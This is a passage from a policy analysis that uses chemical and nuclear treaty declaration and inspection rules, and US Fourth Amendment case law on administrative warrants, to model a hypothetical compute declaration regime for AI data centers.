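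If the same site makes 350 metric tons of acetone, it files the Bureau of Industry and Security's two-page form for unscheduled organics, which identifies the site and describes its activities. In later years it can send a one-page notice that nothing has changed.

The owner, the operator or a senior manager of the facility is responsible for filing, according to *General Information Regarding Declaration, Reporting, and Advance Notification Requirements* from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS can write to any company covered by the rules to check whether it should have filed, and the company has 30 working days to answer. Companies must keep the supporting records for five years, which in this example means until the end of February 2032 if the company files on the due date.

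### The cost of filing and the cost of refusing

The government has to estimate the burden of its forms and renew permission to use them. BIS's *Supporting Statement for Chemical Weapons Convention Declaration and Report Handbook and Forms* (2025) gives a total of 725, made up of 654 filings, 21 inspections and 50 letters that BIS expected to send to check compliance. One site can file several forms in a year, so the number of companies must be lower than 654. PolicyRisk's *Commerce Tracks 725 Firms' Chemicals for Weapons Treaty Compliance* (2025), a summary of the latest renewal notice, mistakes the total for a number of businesses. About three-quarters of the filings concerned unscheduled organics, and no American company had a declared Schedule 1 production facility.

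BIS estimated the total burden at 15,815 hours a year, worth $893,863. Inspections account for 12,117 of those hours. The remaining 3,698, for declarations and letters, average about five hours per document. A Schedule 2 filing takes nearly 12 hours, and a Schedule 3 filing takes two and a half. The "no changes" notice saves only 12 minutes over the full form for unscheduled organics, because the company still has to gather the same records to check whether anything has changed.

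These figures are rough estimates. The hours for each form come from a trial with nine companies before the program began, and only two of them tested the Schedule 3 form. The inspection hours come from mock inspections. BIS priced all the hours at a federal employee's salary, which puts the cost of one inspection at about $32,600. Companies that had been inspected reported an average of $11,928, about half of what BIS found in 2006. The true cost to industry is therefore probably well below the official estimate. The government's cost is also small, with three full-time employees handling the declarations.

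The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Enforcement* rules set a civil penalty of up to $5,000 for willfully failing to file or keep records, and up to $25,000 for each day that a company willfully blocks an inspection. The eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, lists inflation-adjusted maximums of $9,624 and $48,119. Either offense can also bring up to a year in prison.

The fines would mean little to a cloud company. If each accelerator on the hypothetical campus rents for $2 an hour, the campus earns $200,000 an hour when full, and the maximum fine for not filing equals about three minutes of revenue. The prison term would deter more because it applies to the people who make the decision. But prosecutors would have to prove that those people acted knowingly and willfully, which is hard when a rule is new and its terms are disputed.

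### Declarations from companies with no nuclear material

Under the Additional Protocol, by contrast, many companies must declare their work because of its type, with no minimum quantity. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Overview of the U.S. Additional Protocol* (2008) lists these activities. They include making centrifuge rotor tubes, which spin uranium gas to enrich it, zirconium tubes, which hold reactor fuel, and nuclear-grade graphite. They also include building hot cells, the shielded rooms in which technicians handle radioactive material by remote control.

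A company that makes rotor tubes must declare its location, the type of manufacturing, the scale of its operations and its annual capacity, even if it has never handled uranium. A laboratory studying a new enrichment method without nuclear material must declare the project's aims, its activities and its stage of development, from theoretical analysis to demonstration. Uranium mines declare their location, operating status and estimated capacity. Companies report to BIS, or to the NRC for activities it licenses, and the US government sends the IAEA an update every May 15. A company whose activities have not changed can say so in a short report. The maximum civil penalty is now $39,106 per violation.

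The government reports exports to the IAEA more often, once a quarter. If the metalworking company sells 200 tubes to Japan, the next report lists the item, the quantity, the shipping date and where the buyer intends to use the tubes. The IAEA can then ask Japan to confirm that the tubes arrived. It can also ask the United States about an import that another country has reported as an export. Each sale therefore produces records held by two governments, and an undeclared factory that buys its equipment abroad may show up as a mismatch between them.

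This may be the more useful model for computing. A chip maker knows how many accelerators it has sold and to whom. If chip makers and data centers both filed declarations, an inspector could compare them and look for chips that left a factory and never appeared at a declared site. Resale, breakage and chips in transit would produce innocent mismatches, so the comparison would work best for large shipments. A country that makes its own chips could also hide both records, and China is building up its own chip industry.

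The two agreements also require different declarations. Chemical companies mainly report their past activities, while equipment makers under the protocol report their capacity. Capacity is easier to check, since a factory or data center is still there when the inspector arrives, but it would not show what the owner had used the machines for.

### The American attempt to collect compute declarations

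The closest the United States has come to such a system was a rule that BIS proposed on September 11, 2024. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI had told the Commerce Department to use the Defense Production Act to collect information from AI developers and owners of large computing clusters. BIS ran a trial survey, then proposed a permanent requirement. The answers would have stayed with the US government, so the rule was not a step toward an agreement with another country.

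A company would have had to notify BIS every quarter if it was conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations, if it was acquiring or possessed a cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations a second and links between machines faster than 300 gigabits a second, or if it planned to do either within six months. BIS would then have sent questions about the company's training activities, who owned the model weights, how it protected them from theft, and the results of tests in which experts try to make a model do dangerous things. The company would have had 30 days to answer. BIS could also have asked for other information about safety or risks to national security.

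BIS estimated that at most 15 companies would be affected and that answering would take them about 5,000 hours a year in total. That is at least 333 hours per company, compared with about five hours for an average chemical filing. Chemical companies report quantities they already track, whereas AI developers would have had to describe their security and explain test results for which no standard format existed.

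Republican critics of Biden's order objected to using the Defense Production Act to supervise a commercial technology. A government file describing how every leading developer protects its weights would also be a valuable target for spies. BIS invited comments on how to store the information, on the quarterly schedule and on the thresholds. Because the questions were open-ended, developers would find the burden hard to predict, whereas a chemical company can read the whole form before it files.

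Donald Trump revoked the executive order on January 20, 2025, and the proposal never became a final rule. In 2024, BIS also made a separate proposal on foreign customers of American cloud companies.

Whether the invented campus exceeded the cluster limit would have depended on small details. Its peak speed on 16-bit numbers is exactly at the limit, so one more server would have pushed it over. The proposal did not specify what size of number the chips had to multiply. An H100 performs about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so counted that way the campus would have been at about twice the limit.

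If fast links instead joined the developer's 60,000 accelerators to one another but not to the rest of the campus, the largest cluster would perform 6 × 10^19 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, which is below the threshold. Only the developer would then have had to notify BIS, and only because of the size of its training runs.

### A declaration for the invented campus

A workable compute declaration might be modeled on the chemical forms. The example below covers one calendar year and has separate lines for the cloud company and the AI developer. The entries are invented but consistent with the campus described earlier, assuming its chips run at a third of their peak speed all year.

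| Line on the form | Who completes it | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Site, owner, operator and contacts | Cloud company | Name and address |
| Accelerators installed on December 31 | Cloud company | 90,000, H100 class |
| Peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic | Cloud company | 9 × 10^19 operations a second |
| Largest group joined by fast links | Cloud company | 60,000 accelerators |
| Tenants with 1,000 accelerators or more | Cloud company | One AI developer, 60,000 |
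| Expansion planned for next year | Cloud company | 20,000 accelerators from July |
| Training runs above 10^25 operations | AI developer | One, March 2 to April 29, about 10^26 |
| Smaller runs and experiments | AI developer | About 1.8 × 10^26 operations |
| Answering users' requests | AI developer | About 3.5 × 10^26 operations |
| Training runs planned for next year | AI developer | One, between 10^26 and 3 × 10^26 |

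The form leaves out the defense agency's 10,000 accelerators. The chemical rules treat sites leased to the government as government facilities, and the Pentagon reports its own sites separately. The drafters of a compute rule would have to decide whether a block of rented servers counts as a leased site.

The cutoff is 1,000 accelerators because that many H100-class chips, running at a third of peak speed, perform about 10^25 operations in a year. A tenant with fewer chips could not reach that figure even if it trained one model all year. The bank, the hospital group and the small firms would have nothing to file if each rents fewer than 1,000 chips, and the operator would not have to list hundreds of customers who could not train a large model there.

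BIS can also roughly check the two halves of the form against each other. In the 58 days from March 2 to April 29, 60,000 accelerators could perform at most 3 × 10^26 operations. If the developer claimed 5 × 10^26, one of the two companies would have made a mistake. A claim that is too low is harder to catch, because the developer can say that its chips were answering users' requests. BIS would need an inspection to find out whether that was true.

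### Who should file, and when

The chemical rule lets the owner, the operator or a senior manager file, because any of them can find out what the plant made. At the campus, only the developer knows which jobs were training runs and how large they were, so the operator and large tenants should each file what they know. If the cloud company filed alone, it would have to guess or demand information that its customer may be entitled to keep private. BIS also needs the operator's filing, because otherwise it would have no independent figure to compare with the tenants' answers.

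Tenants also have to file because they can rent from several clouds. A developer that rents 20,000 accelerators from each of three providers looks like a medium-sized customer to each of them. BIS can see the total only if the operators name their large tenants or the developer reports its own total. The chemical rules already do something similar when a Schedule 2 site changes hands during the year. The old and new owners each report their part, even if neither exceeds the threshold, and BIS adds the parts together. A compute rule should treat a training run that moves between data centers the same way, instead of copying the rule that counts each chemical plant separately.

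A yearly form would be too slow. If the developer rented the whole campus for a run of 10^26 operations and started on January 4, 2027, the run would take about 35 days and finish around February 8. On the timetable for chemical declarations, the form would not be due at BIS until February 28, 2028. By then the company could have sold the model for a year and trained its successor. A quarterly form would arrive sooner, but a 35-day run could still start and finish before it was due.

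The chemical system deals with timing through forecasts, and a compute rule could do the same. Developers would describe large runs planned for the next year and notify BIS at least 15 days before starting one they had not forecast. They would also report when a run grew by more than 20 percent. But developers often do not know the size of a run in advance, because they stop runs that go badly and extend ones that go well, so they would routinely have to amend their forecasts. Forecasts would also be among the most valuable secrets on the form, because a rival could use them to learn when the next model was coming.

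### Why a ton stays a ton and an operation does not

The thresholds for chemicals have barely changed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's early rules, which called for data from 1994 to 1996, set the same Schedule 2 triggers as today (1 kilogram, 100 kilograms and 1 metric ton) and the same thresholds for unscheduled organics. The thresholds last because the amount of a chemical needed to cause harm does not fall over time. Molecular weights determine how much thiodiglycol is needed for a ton of mustard gas, and neither those weights nor the dose that injures a person has changed since 1917.

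Neither part of the 2024 compute thresholds has that kind of anchor. In 2025, customers were installing large numbers of Nvidia's next generation of chips after the H100. These are about two and a half times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic, so a cluster reaches the limit with roughly 40,000 chips instead of 100,000. A threshold that covered a handful of companies in 2024 covers more of them each year, whether or not their work has become more dangerous.

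Improvements in training methods have the opposite effect. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Their range was 5 to 14 months, and they measured performance on text prediction, which is not the same as danger. Still, the compute needed was clearly falling, and a later example fits that trend. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, used 2,048 export-grade Nvidia chips for about 2.8 million chip-hours. Assuming the chips ran at a third of peak speed, that is about 3 × 10^24 operations, one-thirtieth of BIS's threshold. The chip-hour figure is the company's own and omits earlier experiments, but even several times as much compute would have stayed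 well under the threshold. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which it built from V3 and which came close to OpenAI's best publicly available model on mathematics and coding tests.

The threshold also covered only training, just as developers began to spend more compute on running their models. On September 12, 2024, the day after BIS published its proposal, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. That December, a successor, o3, scored 76 percent on the ARC Prize Foundation's visual puzzles in a low-compute setting and 88 percent with about 172 times as much compute and no additional training. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less compute to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5, an older and generally weaker model, although Epoch expected later models to need more. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford,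 argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that rules based on training compute become much less effective if capability comes increasingly from the compute spent running a model.

A training threshold can still be useful for choosing whom to question. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend it as a first filter because regulators can estimate training compute before a model exists and because the threshold leaves out most small developers. A chemical threshold has the same role, since making 31 metric tons of phosgene is not evidence of a weapons program. But a compute filter lets more through every year, and no test result shows when it has stopped working.

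Counting installed hardware avoids part of this problem, since a campus with 90,000 accelerators must declare them whether it uses them to train models or to run them. The export rule that the US government is reportedly preparing for foreign data centers counts hardware, with a limit less than a hundredth of the 2024 cluster threshold. A hardware limit still needs regular revision as chips improve. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, which also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations, requires a state agency to review its definitions every year.

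Annual revision would be much harder under an international agreement. The CWC has a simplified procedure for changing its schedules, but members have used it to add new families of chemicals only after the 2018 poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, with a nerve agent that was not on the schedules. The additions took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, it falls about tenfold in 27 months. Negotiators would therefore do better to agree on the method for setting a compute threshold and let a technical body change the number without asking members to consent again.

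## Consent, warrants and the Fourth Amendment

Checking a declaration usually means sending people into a private building, and the Fourth Amendment limits when the government may do that. The amendment forbids unreasonable searches and allows warrants only on "probable cause", which in a criminal case means good reason to believe that a search will turn up evidence of a crime. The OPCW has no such reason when it chooses a plant for a routine inspection, and may choose it at random. The amendment still applies to its inspectors, because American officials authorize each visit and bring them to the site.

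### Warrants without suspicion

City inspections raised the same problem decades before the chemical treaty. In *Frank v. Maryland* (1959), the Supreme Court ruled that a Baltimore health official could look for rats in a private house without a warrant. The Court reversed itself in *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967). A San Francisco tenant had repeatedly turned away housing inspectors, and the justices ruled that the city needed a warrant if an occupant objected. On the same day, *See v. City of Seattle* extended the rule to businesses after a warehouse owner refused a fire inspection.

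Ordinary probable cause would have been too strict a test, since an inspector rarely knows about bad wiring before seeing it. The Court therefore gave the term a second meaning. As Hans explains in *Curing Administrative Search Decay* (2018), a judge may authorize an inspection if the building meets "reasonable legislative or administrative standards", such as the time since the last visit, the type of building or the condition of the neighborhood. The judge asks only whether the inspectors chose the building by a sensible method, not whether the owner has probably broken the rules. Lawyers call this an administrative warrant. In *See*, the Court added a protection that matters for treaty inspections by allowing a business to have a court review the demand before it is penalized for refusing.

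In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court applied these rules to a national inspection program. The law that created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) let its inspectors enter almost any American workplace without a warrant. An electrical and plumbing contractor in Idaho refused to admit an inspector, and the Court ruled in the contractor's favor. According to Justia's *Searches and Inspections in Noncriminal Cases*, the Court reasoned that inspectors had complete freedom to decide which businesses to visit and when, and that requiring warrants would not burden the agency much because most businesses would consent. If a business refused, OSHA could get a warrant by showing that it had chosen the business under a general administrative plan.

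### The exception for closely regulated industries

Closely regulated businesses get less Fourth Amendment protection. The Court accepted that Congress could authorize warrantless inspections of liquor dealers in *Colonnade Catering v. United States* (1970) and of gun dealers in *United States v. Biswell* (1972). It reasoned that people who enter these trades know how closely the government watches them, and so give up much of the privacy that other business owners expect.

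In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), the Court allowed warrantless inspections of mines. Federal law required at least four inspections a year of each underground mine and two of each surface mine, under detailed safety standards. If an owner refused entry, the government had to sue, so the owner could object in court before inspectors got in. The Court thought these rules protected owners about as well as a warrant would. It also rejected the idea that an industry must have a long history of regulation before warrantless inspections are allowed, because that would exempt new and very dangerous industries such as nuclear power.

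*New York v. Burger* (1987), a case about a Brooklyn junkyard, turned this reasoning into a three-part test. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, warrantless inspections must be necessary to the regulation, and the rules must be regular and specific enough to replace a warrant. The Court upheld the junkyard inspection, although police carried it out and found stolen vehicles.

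In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court rejected the city's argument that hotels fall under the exception for closely regulated industries. Los Angeles had made it a crime for hotel owners to refuse to show police their guest registers. The Court noted that it had recognized only four such industries in 45 years: liquor, firearms, mining and junkyards. Hotels differed partly because nothing inherent in running one poses "a clear and significant risk to the public welfare". For businesses outside the exception, the Court required that owners have a chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they face any penalty.

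Lower courts have been more generous to the government. Frank Thompson, a Maine lobsterman, challenged a rule that requires federally permitted boats to carry a GPS device that reports their position minute by minute. In November 2025 the federal appeals court in Boston upheld the rule as an administrative search of a closely regulated industry, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Thompson v. Wilson* (2025). The challengers complain that judges have stretched that category to pharmacies, day care, fisheries and jewelers, according to Reason's *Maine Lobsterman Asks the Supreme Court To Strike Down a Rule* (2026). The Supreme Court declined to hear Thompson's appeal on October 5, 2026, as AP reported in *Supreme Court declines to hear the case of a lobster fisherman*. The refusal leaves the rule in place but does not decide whether the lower court was right.

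The case left open whether a closely regulated business keeps the right to a review before penalties. The Liberty Justice Center (2026), a law firm that litigates against government power, argued that it does in a brief it later withdrew. The brief cited two 2025 appeals court decisions that let states demand business records because state law gave the businesses a way to object in court first.

### The statute for chemical plants

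Government lawyers considered the closely regulated industry exception for the chemical treaty while diplomats were still negotiating it. Stockton (1992), in *Harmonizing the Chemical Weapons Convention with the United States Constitution*, a study for the Defense Nuclear Agency, warned that the draft treaty provided for inspections without warrants. The study proposed that Congress regulate Schedule 1 and 2 plants so thoroughly that routine inspections would need no warrant. The same regulation would cover challenge inspections of declared plants, because a judge who refused a warrant could put the United States in breach of the treaty.

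Congress required either consent or a warrant for every inspection of a private site. That looks prudent after *Patel*. If the statute had relied on the exception for closely regulated industries, a single company could have challenged the whole inspection system by arguing that chemical manufacturing, like running a hotel and unlike mining, falls outside the exception.

The procedure is in section 6725 of Title 22 of the U.S. Code. The government must first ask the owner, operator, occupant or agent in charge for consent, and that person may refuse "for any reason or no reason". The government may then apply to a federal magistrate judge for a warrant. The judge hears only from the government (*ex parte*) unless the government requests otherwise.

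According to BIS's *Initial and Routine Inspections of Declared Facilities*, BIS asks for consent when it notifies the company of the inspection and will seek a warrant if the company has not agreed within four hours. A company that cannot reach its lawyer in that time may therefore be treated as if it had refused.

A company that consents to an inspection opens any area, item or record that the inspectors need for their task and makes its staff available for interviews, although some military technology stays off limits without government permission. If the company and the inspectors disagree about whether a request is reasonable, the leader of the American escort team decides. A company with a sensitive process might prefer a warrant, which must list the items, documents and areas to search, but it would have no say in how the government wrote that list. With consent, the company can negotiate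 with the escort team throughout the visit.

For a routine inspection, the judge must "promptly" issue a warrant if the government's affidavit, or sworn statement, covers eight points. Several are formalities. The government must state that the convention is in force, that the site must report and is open to routine inspection, and that the visit will not exceed the treaty's time limit unless the company agrees. It must also specify what the inspectors will search, the earliest start and the latest finish.

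The affidavit must also give the purpose of the visit, which depends on the type of chemical. At a Schedule 3 plant, for example, it is to check that the plant's activities match its declaration. The affidavit need not include any reason to suspect that the declaration is wrong.

The affidavit must show how the OPCW chose the site, and the government must give the judge whatever the OPCW has told it about the selection. For Schedule 3 and unscheduled organic chemicals, the choice must be random, weighted for geographical balance and for what the OPCW knows about each site, and is typically made by software. For Schedule 2, the OPCW considers the danger of the chemical, the characteristics and activities of the plant, and earlier inspection results. For Schedule 1, risk determines how often and how intensively inspectors visit. These are the neutral criteria that *Camara* and *Barlow's* called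 for.

Eighth, for every class except Schedule 1, the affidavit must show that the site has had "not more than 1" routine inspection in the current calendar year. This leaves room for a second, so BIS puts the maximum at two a year for each site.

The treaty also limits inspections in the United States to 20 a year for Schedule 3 and unscheduled chemicals combined. Each member's annual cap is three inspections plus 5 percent of its declared sites in these classes, or 20 if that is lower. If about 500 American sites fall into these classes, each would be inspected at most once every 25 years on average. Inspections of Schedule 2 sites do not count toward the 20.

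The U.S. Code also requires an FBI agent to accompany inspectors on every visit, except those to the government's own chemical weapons destruction plants, and bars employees of OSHA and the Environmental Protection Agency from going along. The ban reassures companies that a treaty inspection will not turn into a pollution case, though the FBI agent's presence may be less reassuring.

### When a refusal becomes illegal

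Section 6726 makes it unlawful to "willfully" refuse, delay or disrupt an inspection "authorized by this chapter". A company that withholds consent, which the previous section allows it to do for no reason, can therefore face a daily fine and prison.

The two sections are consistent if an inspection without consent is not "authorized" until a judge issues a warrant. On this reading, the Ohio thiodiglycol plant could refuse consent without breaking the law, but its manager would commit an offense by locking the gate when BIS returned with a warrant. The company would also get the review before penalties that *See* required. A manager who consented and then obstructed the inspectors would face more legal risk than one who refused at the start.

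A 2025 immigration case in Texas exposed a possible weakness in the warrant procedure. The government wanted an administrative warrant to enter a business, search its locked rooms and detain workers without legal status. Magistrate Judge Andrew Edison refused, according to the law blog Inside Privacy. He considered the search "inherently criminal" because employers can now face criminal penalties for hiring such workers, so he required ordinary probable cause.

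A chemical company could try the same argument, since routine inspections check for undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals and making nerve agent is a serious federal crime. The government would have a good answer in *Burger*, where the Court allowed regulatory inspections that also turned up evidence of crime. It could add that the OPCW picks sites without suspecting anyone, whereas the Texas raid targeted a particular business and was meant to find people. Edison's decision does not bind other judges, and it rested partly on the unlimited scope of the search. The 1992 study proposed a more complete solution, which was to bar prosecutors from using evidence that inspectors found.

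### Challenge inspections need evidence of a crime

A company can also refuse a challenge inspection, and the government then needs a criminal search warrant. Under BIS's *CWC Clarification Procedures (Consultations and Challenge Inspections)*, the company again has four hours to consent. If it does not, BIS helps the Justice Department apply for the warrant.

The U.S. Code requires the government to give the judge the accusing country's evidence or reasons, along with the inspection's planned areas, records, samples and duration. The government must also supply any other evidence of probable cause to believe that someone has violated or is violating the CWC Implementation Act.

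As a result, a country that accuses an American company of making nerve agent may find it harder to get inspectors inside than the OPCW does when it selects a paint factory at random. Constitutional law partly explains the difference, because courts allow searches without suspicion only when nobody is singled out. The study by Stockton had suggested a looser standard, administrative probable cause, even for undeclared sites, but Congress chose a stricter one.

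### The nuclear statute

The law for the Additional Protocol, in the U.S. Code's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, copies much of this procedure, including the right to refuse for any reason or none, the one-sided hearing and a similar affidavit. A company has four hours to consent once it has notice of an IAEA visit, according to a copy of the BIS rules on the reference site LegalFix. If access to a location is impossible, BIS can ask a neighboring site for consent instead, according to the eCFR's *Obtaining consent or warrants to conduct complementary access*.

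The nuclear statute does not provide for criminal warrants, because the IAEA has no equivalent of a challenge inspection. The government can justify the choice of site by showing probable cause, based on specific evidence, that a declaration is wrong or incomplete and that the site contains evidence of this. Alternatively, it can show that the site was selected under a general plan with neutral criteria. The statute sets no annual limit on visits.

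Many IAEA requests would fit neither description well. The agency does not work through a list of sites, and it may have only a question, such as why a satellite image shows a building that no declaration mentions, which is weaker than specific evidence of a false declaration. The US government could probably still get a warrant by arguing that unexplained inconsistencies are a neutral criterion, but a company's lawyers could contest that argument.

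IAEA inspectors who are already at a site can ask to see another part of it on two hours' notice or less. The government may then let them in without consent or a warrant "to the extent such access is consistent with the Fourth Amendment", a limit that Congress left the courts to define.

Refusing an inspection after a warrant is issued carries penalties of up to five years in prison, heavier than those under the chemical statute. The government can also ask a federal court to order the company to comply.

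### Could a judge put the country in breach?

The 1992 study focused mainly on the risk that a judge would refuse to let inspectors in. The treaty requires the United States to admit them within days, but under the statute their entry depends on a judge who owes the treaty no special deference. Even a judge who approved the inspection might take too long to meet the treaty's deadline.

The US government has little time to get a warrant for a routine inspection, but probably enough. The OPCW must notify it at least 48 hours before inspectors reach a Schedule 2 site. The government has six hours to pass on the notice and the company has four to reply, which leaves about 38 hours. For Schedule 3 and unscheduled chemicals, the notice is 120 hours and about 110 remain. The affidavit mostly requires facts that BIS already holds. If it covers the eight points, the statute requires the judge to issue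 the warrant, so a judge could refuse only on constitutional grounds.

Warrants are harder to get for challenge inspections, because the OPCW may give only 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land and prosecutors cannot be sure of having the evidence they need. The final treaty eased this problem by allowing up to 108 hours between the inspectors' arrival in the country and their entry to the site, which gives prosecutors about five days in all. It also requires a government to allow the greatest access it can, "taking into account any constitutional obligations" on searches and property. If an American judge found no probable cause, Washington could argue that it had complied with the treaty, but the country that requested the inspection would probably not be convinced.

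The president can also refuse an inspection on national security grounds without involving a court.

Companies also have good reasons to consent. A refusal delays the visit by a day or two at most, and it draws the attention of BIS, which decides many of these companies' export license applications. A legal fight would soon cost more than the inspection. BIS's rules describe how it would seek a warrant but do not include a count of refusals, so it is unclear from them whether any company has forced it to get one. The criminal warrant is almost certainly untested, because no member demanded a challenge inspection in the convention's first quarter century.

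### Are data centers closely regulated?

If courts treated large data centers like mines, Congress could let inspectors in without warrants. The best argument for treating them this way is the remark about nuclear power in *Dewey*. A Congress that had just approved a compute agreement would presumably declare that training very large models endangers the public, and judges would give that finding some weight. The lobster case also shows that at least one federal appeals court applies the category of closely regulated industries broadly, although fishing has a long history of government regulation.

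*Patel* weighs against warrantless inspection of data centers. Mining is dangerous wherever it takes place, but the danger at the invented campus depends on what one tenant does there. The bank and the hospital group use the same kind of machine for work that threatens nobody. The industry also has little history of supervision. BIS controls the export of the chips, and data centers need building and environmental permits like other large projects. In *Patel*, the Court held that licenses and taxes for hotels did not amount to comprehensive regulation. Chemical plants are regulated far more heavily than data centers, and Congress still gave them the protection of warrants.

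A compute statute would also struggle with the second part of the *Burger* test, which requires that warrantless inspections be necessary. The usual justification is the need for surprise, but an agreement modeled on the CWC would give that up by providing at least a day or two of notice. Nobody could remove the campus's 11,250 declared servers in that time.

Logs are different because a technician could delete them in minutes. Los Angeles made a similar argument about hotel registers, and the Court rejected it because it would apply to any records that the government requires a business to keep. Police who feared tampering could guard the register while they waited for a warrant. For a data center, Congress could require operators and large tenants to preserve their logs and make it a crime to delete them once notice arrives. That would protect the evidence better than skipping the warrant,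 because a technician could still delete logs while an inspector was on the way from the front gate to the server.

The 1992 study also suggested avoiding the need for a warrant by making government contractors agree to inspections as a condition of their contracts. The government could write such a clause into its contract with the cloud company, which already has a defense agency as a tenant. According to the study, a waiver would hold up if it was rationally related to the government's interest. But a clause requiring the company to open the defense agency's servers to foreign inspectors would be absurd, and one covering only the commercial halls would have little to do with the defense contract. The waiver would also leave out data centers with no federal customers. Congress would do better to copy the chemical statute, which works whether or not the industry is closely regulated.

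### Who can say yes at the campus

At a chemical plant, the company that consents to an inspection usually runs the process that inspectors want to see. At the hypothetical campus, the cloud company owns the building and operates the machines, so it can consent to inspectors walking through the halls and counting accelerators. The AI developer may have no employees on site. Because it uses the building only over a network, it would have trouble claiming to be an "occupant", the term in the chemical statute.

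If the developer rents a locked room and keeps its own servers there, a court might find that the landlord cannot consent to a search of the room. The Supreme Court held in *Stoner v. California* (1964) that a hotel clerk could not consent to a search of a guest's room. Customers' data raises a separate question, because the Court held in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) that police conduct a search when they get users' location history from Google, according to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court's Chatrie Decision Extends Fourth Amendment Protection to Location Data*.

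A statute on compute inspections should specify whose consent is needed for each part of an inspection. The simplest rule would let the operator consent to inspection of the building and hardware, but require the tenant's consent or a warrant for the tenant's own records.

### An affidavit for the campus

Suppose the United States and China have an agreement requiring compute declarations, and a cloud company refuses a routine visit the following June. The draft below uses the eight points of the chemical statute.

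| What the affidavit must show | Draft for the campus | What is missing today |
|---|---|---|
| The agreement is in force | The compute agreement is in force for the United States | The agreement |
| The site must report and is open to routine inspection | The operator declared 90,000 accelerators, which is above the inspection threshold | A statute and a threshold |
| Purpose | To check the declared number of accelerators and the declared training runs | An accepted method for checking a training run |
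| Items, documents and areas to search | All accelerator halls except the defense agency's; equipment inventory; power records; job logs for the developer's 60,000 accelerators, March 2 to April 29 | An agreed list of records |
| Earlier visits | The campus has had no routine visit this year, and the national total is below the limit | Both limits |
| Selection | The inspecting body drew the campus at random from all declared sites, with more weight for larger ones | The inspecting body and its selection rule |
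| Dates and times | No earlier than 8 a.m. on June 14 and no later than 6 p.m. on June 18 | Nothing |
| Length | At most 96 hours, unless the operator agrees to more | A time limit |

Negotiators and Congress could fill most of the gaps by choosing a number or setting up an office. The limits on visits would need some thought, because there are far fewer large data centers than chemical plants. If 40 campuses filed declarations, the chemical treaty's formula would allow five visits a year, and each campus would have about a one in eight chance of being drawn. That is a much heavier burden than a typical chemical plant faces, although a campus worth billions of dollars can bear it more easily. Random selection also matters less with so few sites, because the inspecting body could visit every campus in turn. A judge would readily accept the time since the last visit as a neutral criterion,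 since *Camara* mentions it.

The affidavit's purpose line is harder to fill in. A chemical inspector looks for a substance that instruments can detect. Inspectors checking a developer's claim to have made one training run of 10^26 operations would have no physical residue to test, so the affidavit would have to name a purpose that the visit may be unable to achieve. A judge would probably issue the warrant anyway, because the statute requires only that the affidavit state the purpose. But the company could reasonably object to the intrusion if inspectors had no way of checking the claim.

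The chemical statute lets inspectors examine records only "within the premises inspected". The developer's job logs might be on a server in another state, and a warrant for the campus would not cover them. BIS's rules for chemical plants already let companies provide records by remote computer access, but the developer would first need to have a duty to provide them. Congress could create that duty by authorizing subpoenas to tenants such as the developer, which *See* allows if the demand is limited in scope and the tenant can challenge it in court before facing penalties.

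The chemical statute also excludes research data, along with pricing, sales and personnel data, unless the convention requires inspectors to see it. This protection is sensible for a chemical plant and rarely gets in the way, because inspectors care about what the plant produced. But at the campus, the records of a training run are research data. If Congress copied the exclusion word for word, the developer could argue that it covers almost everything in the fourth row of the table except the inventory and the power records. The agreement would have to state which training records inspectors may see.

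A challenge inspection of the campus would need much more than this affidavit. If China accused the developer of hiding a second large training run, the Justice Department would have to swear that there was probable cause to believe someone had broken American law. Its evidence might come from Chinese intelligence that Beijing would not explain and American officials could not confirm. A gap between the chips a manufacturer had shipped and those the operator had declared would be better evidence, as would testimony from an engineer, but high electricity use alone would prove little.

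The agreement would also have to make the hidden run itself a violation. If it required only declarations, the crime would be a false filing, and prosecutors would need evidence that the developer's declaration was wrong before they could send inspectors to check it.

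## How the inspections run and what the record shows

Once a company consents or a judge signs a warrant, every routine chemical inspection follows much the same course. The thiodiglycol plant in Ohio, which produced enough in 2026 to be subject to routine inspection, can serve as the example. A new Schedule 2 plant of that size must be inspected within a year of declaring, so suppose its first inspection was in 2026 and the OPCW picks it again the next spring.

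### A week at the Ohio plant

Suppose the OPCW notifies the State Department at 9 a.m. on Monday, May 3, 2027, 48 hours before its inspectors reach the plant. The department has until 3 p.m. to send the company a written notice with the inspectors' names, the type of visit and the basis for choosing the plant. BIS writes separately to the contact person on the declaration to ask whether the company consents, and the company has four hours to answer. BIS also asks whether the company wants help preparing.

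An advance team provides the help for free. According to BIS's *Part 716*, the regulation on these visits, the team generally reaches the area one or two days after the OPCW's notice. In Ohio, it might arrive on Tuesday morning or at the same time as the inspectors. BIS's *CWC Industry Inspection Preparation Handbook* therefore advises companies to do most of the work before any notice comes, by checking the declaration against their records, drafting the opening briefing and listing their secrets.

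The inspectors arrive on Wednesday at 9 a.m. with a copy of the declaration, escorted by an American host team. According to BIS's 2006 review, the team had six to eight officials from the Commerce and Defense departments, plus an FBI agent required by law. BIS planned to cut the team by one or two people.

The company first gives a briefing, which may last up to three hours and does not count toward the inspection's time limit. Managers explain the safety rules and alarms, show the boundaries of the declared site, describe the process with a flow diagram and list the scheduled chemicals on the premises, including any they did not have to declare. They can also correct the declaration during the briefing.

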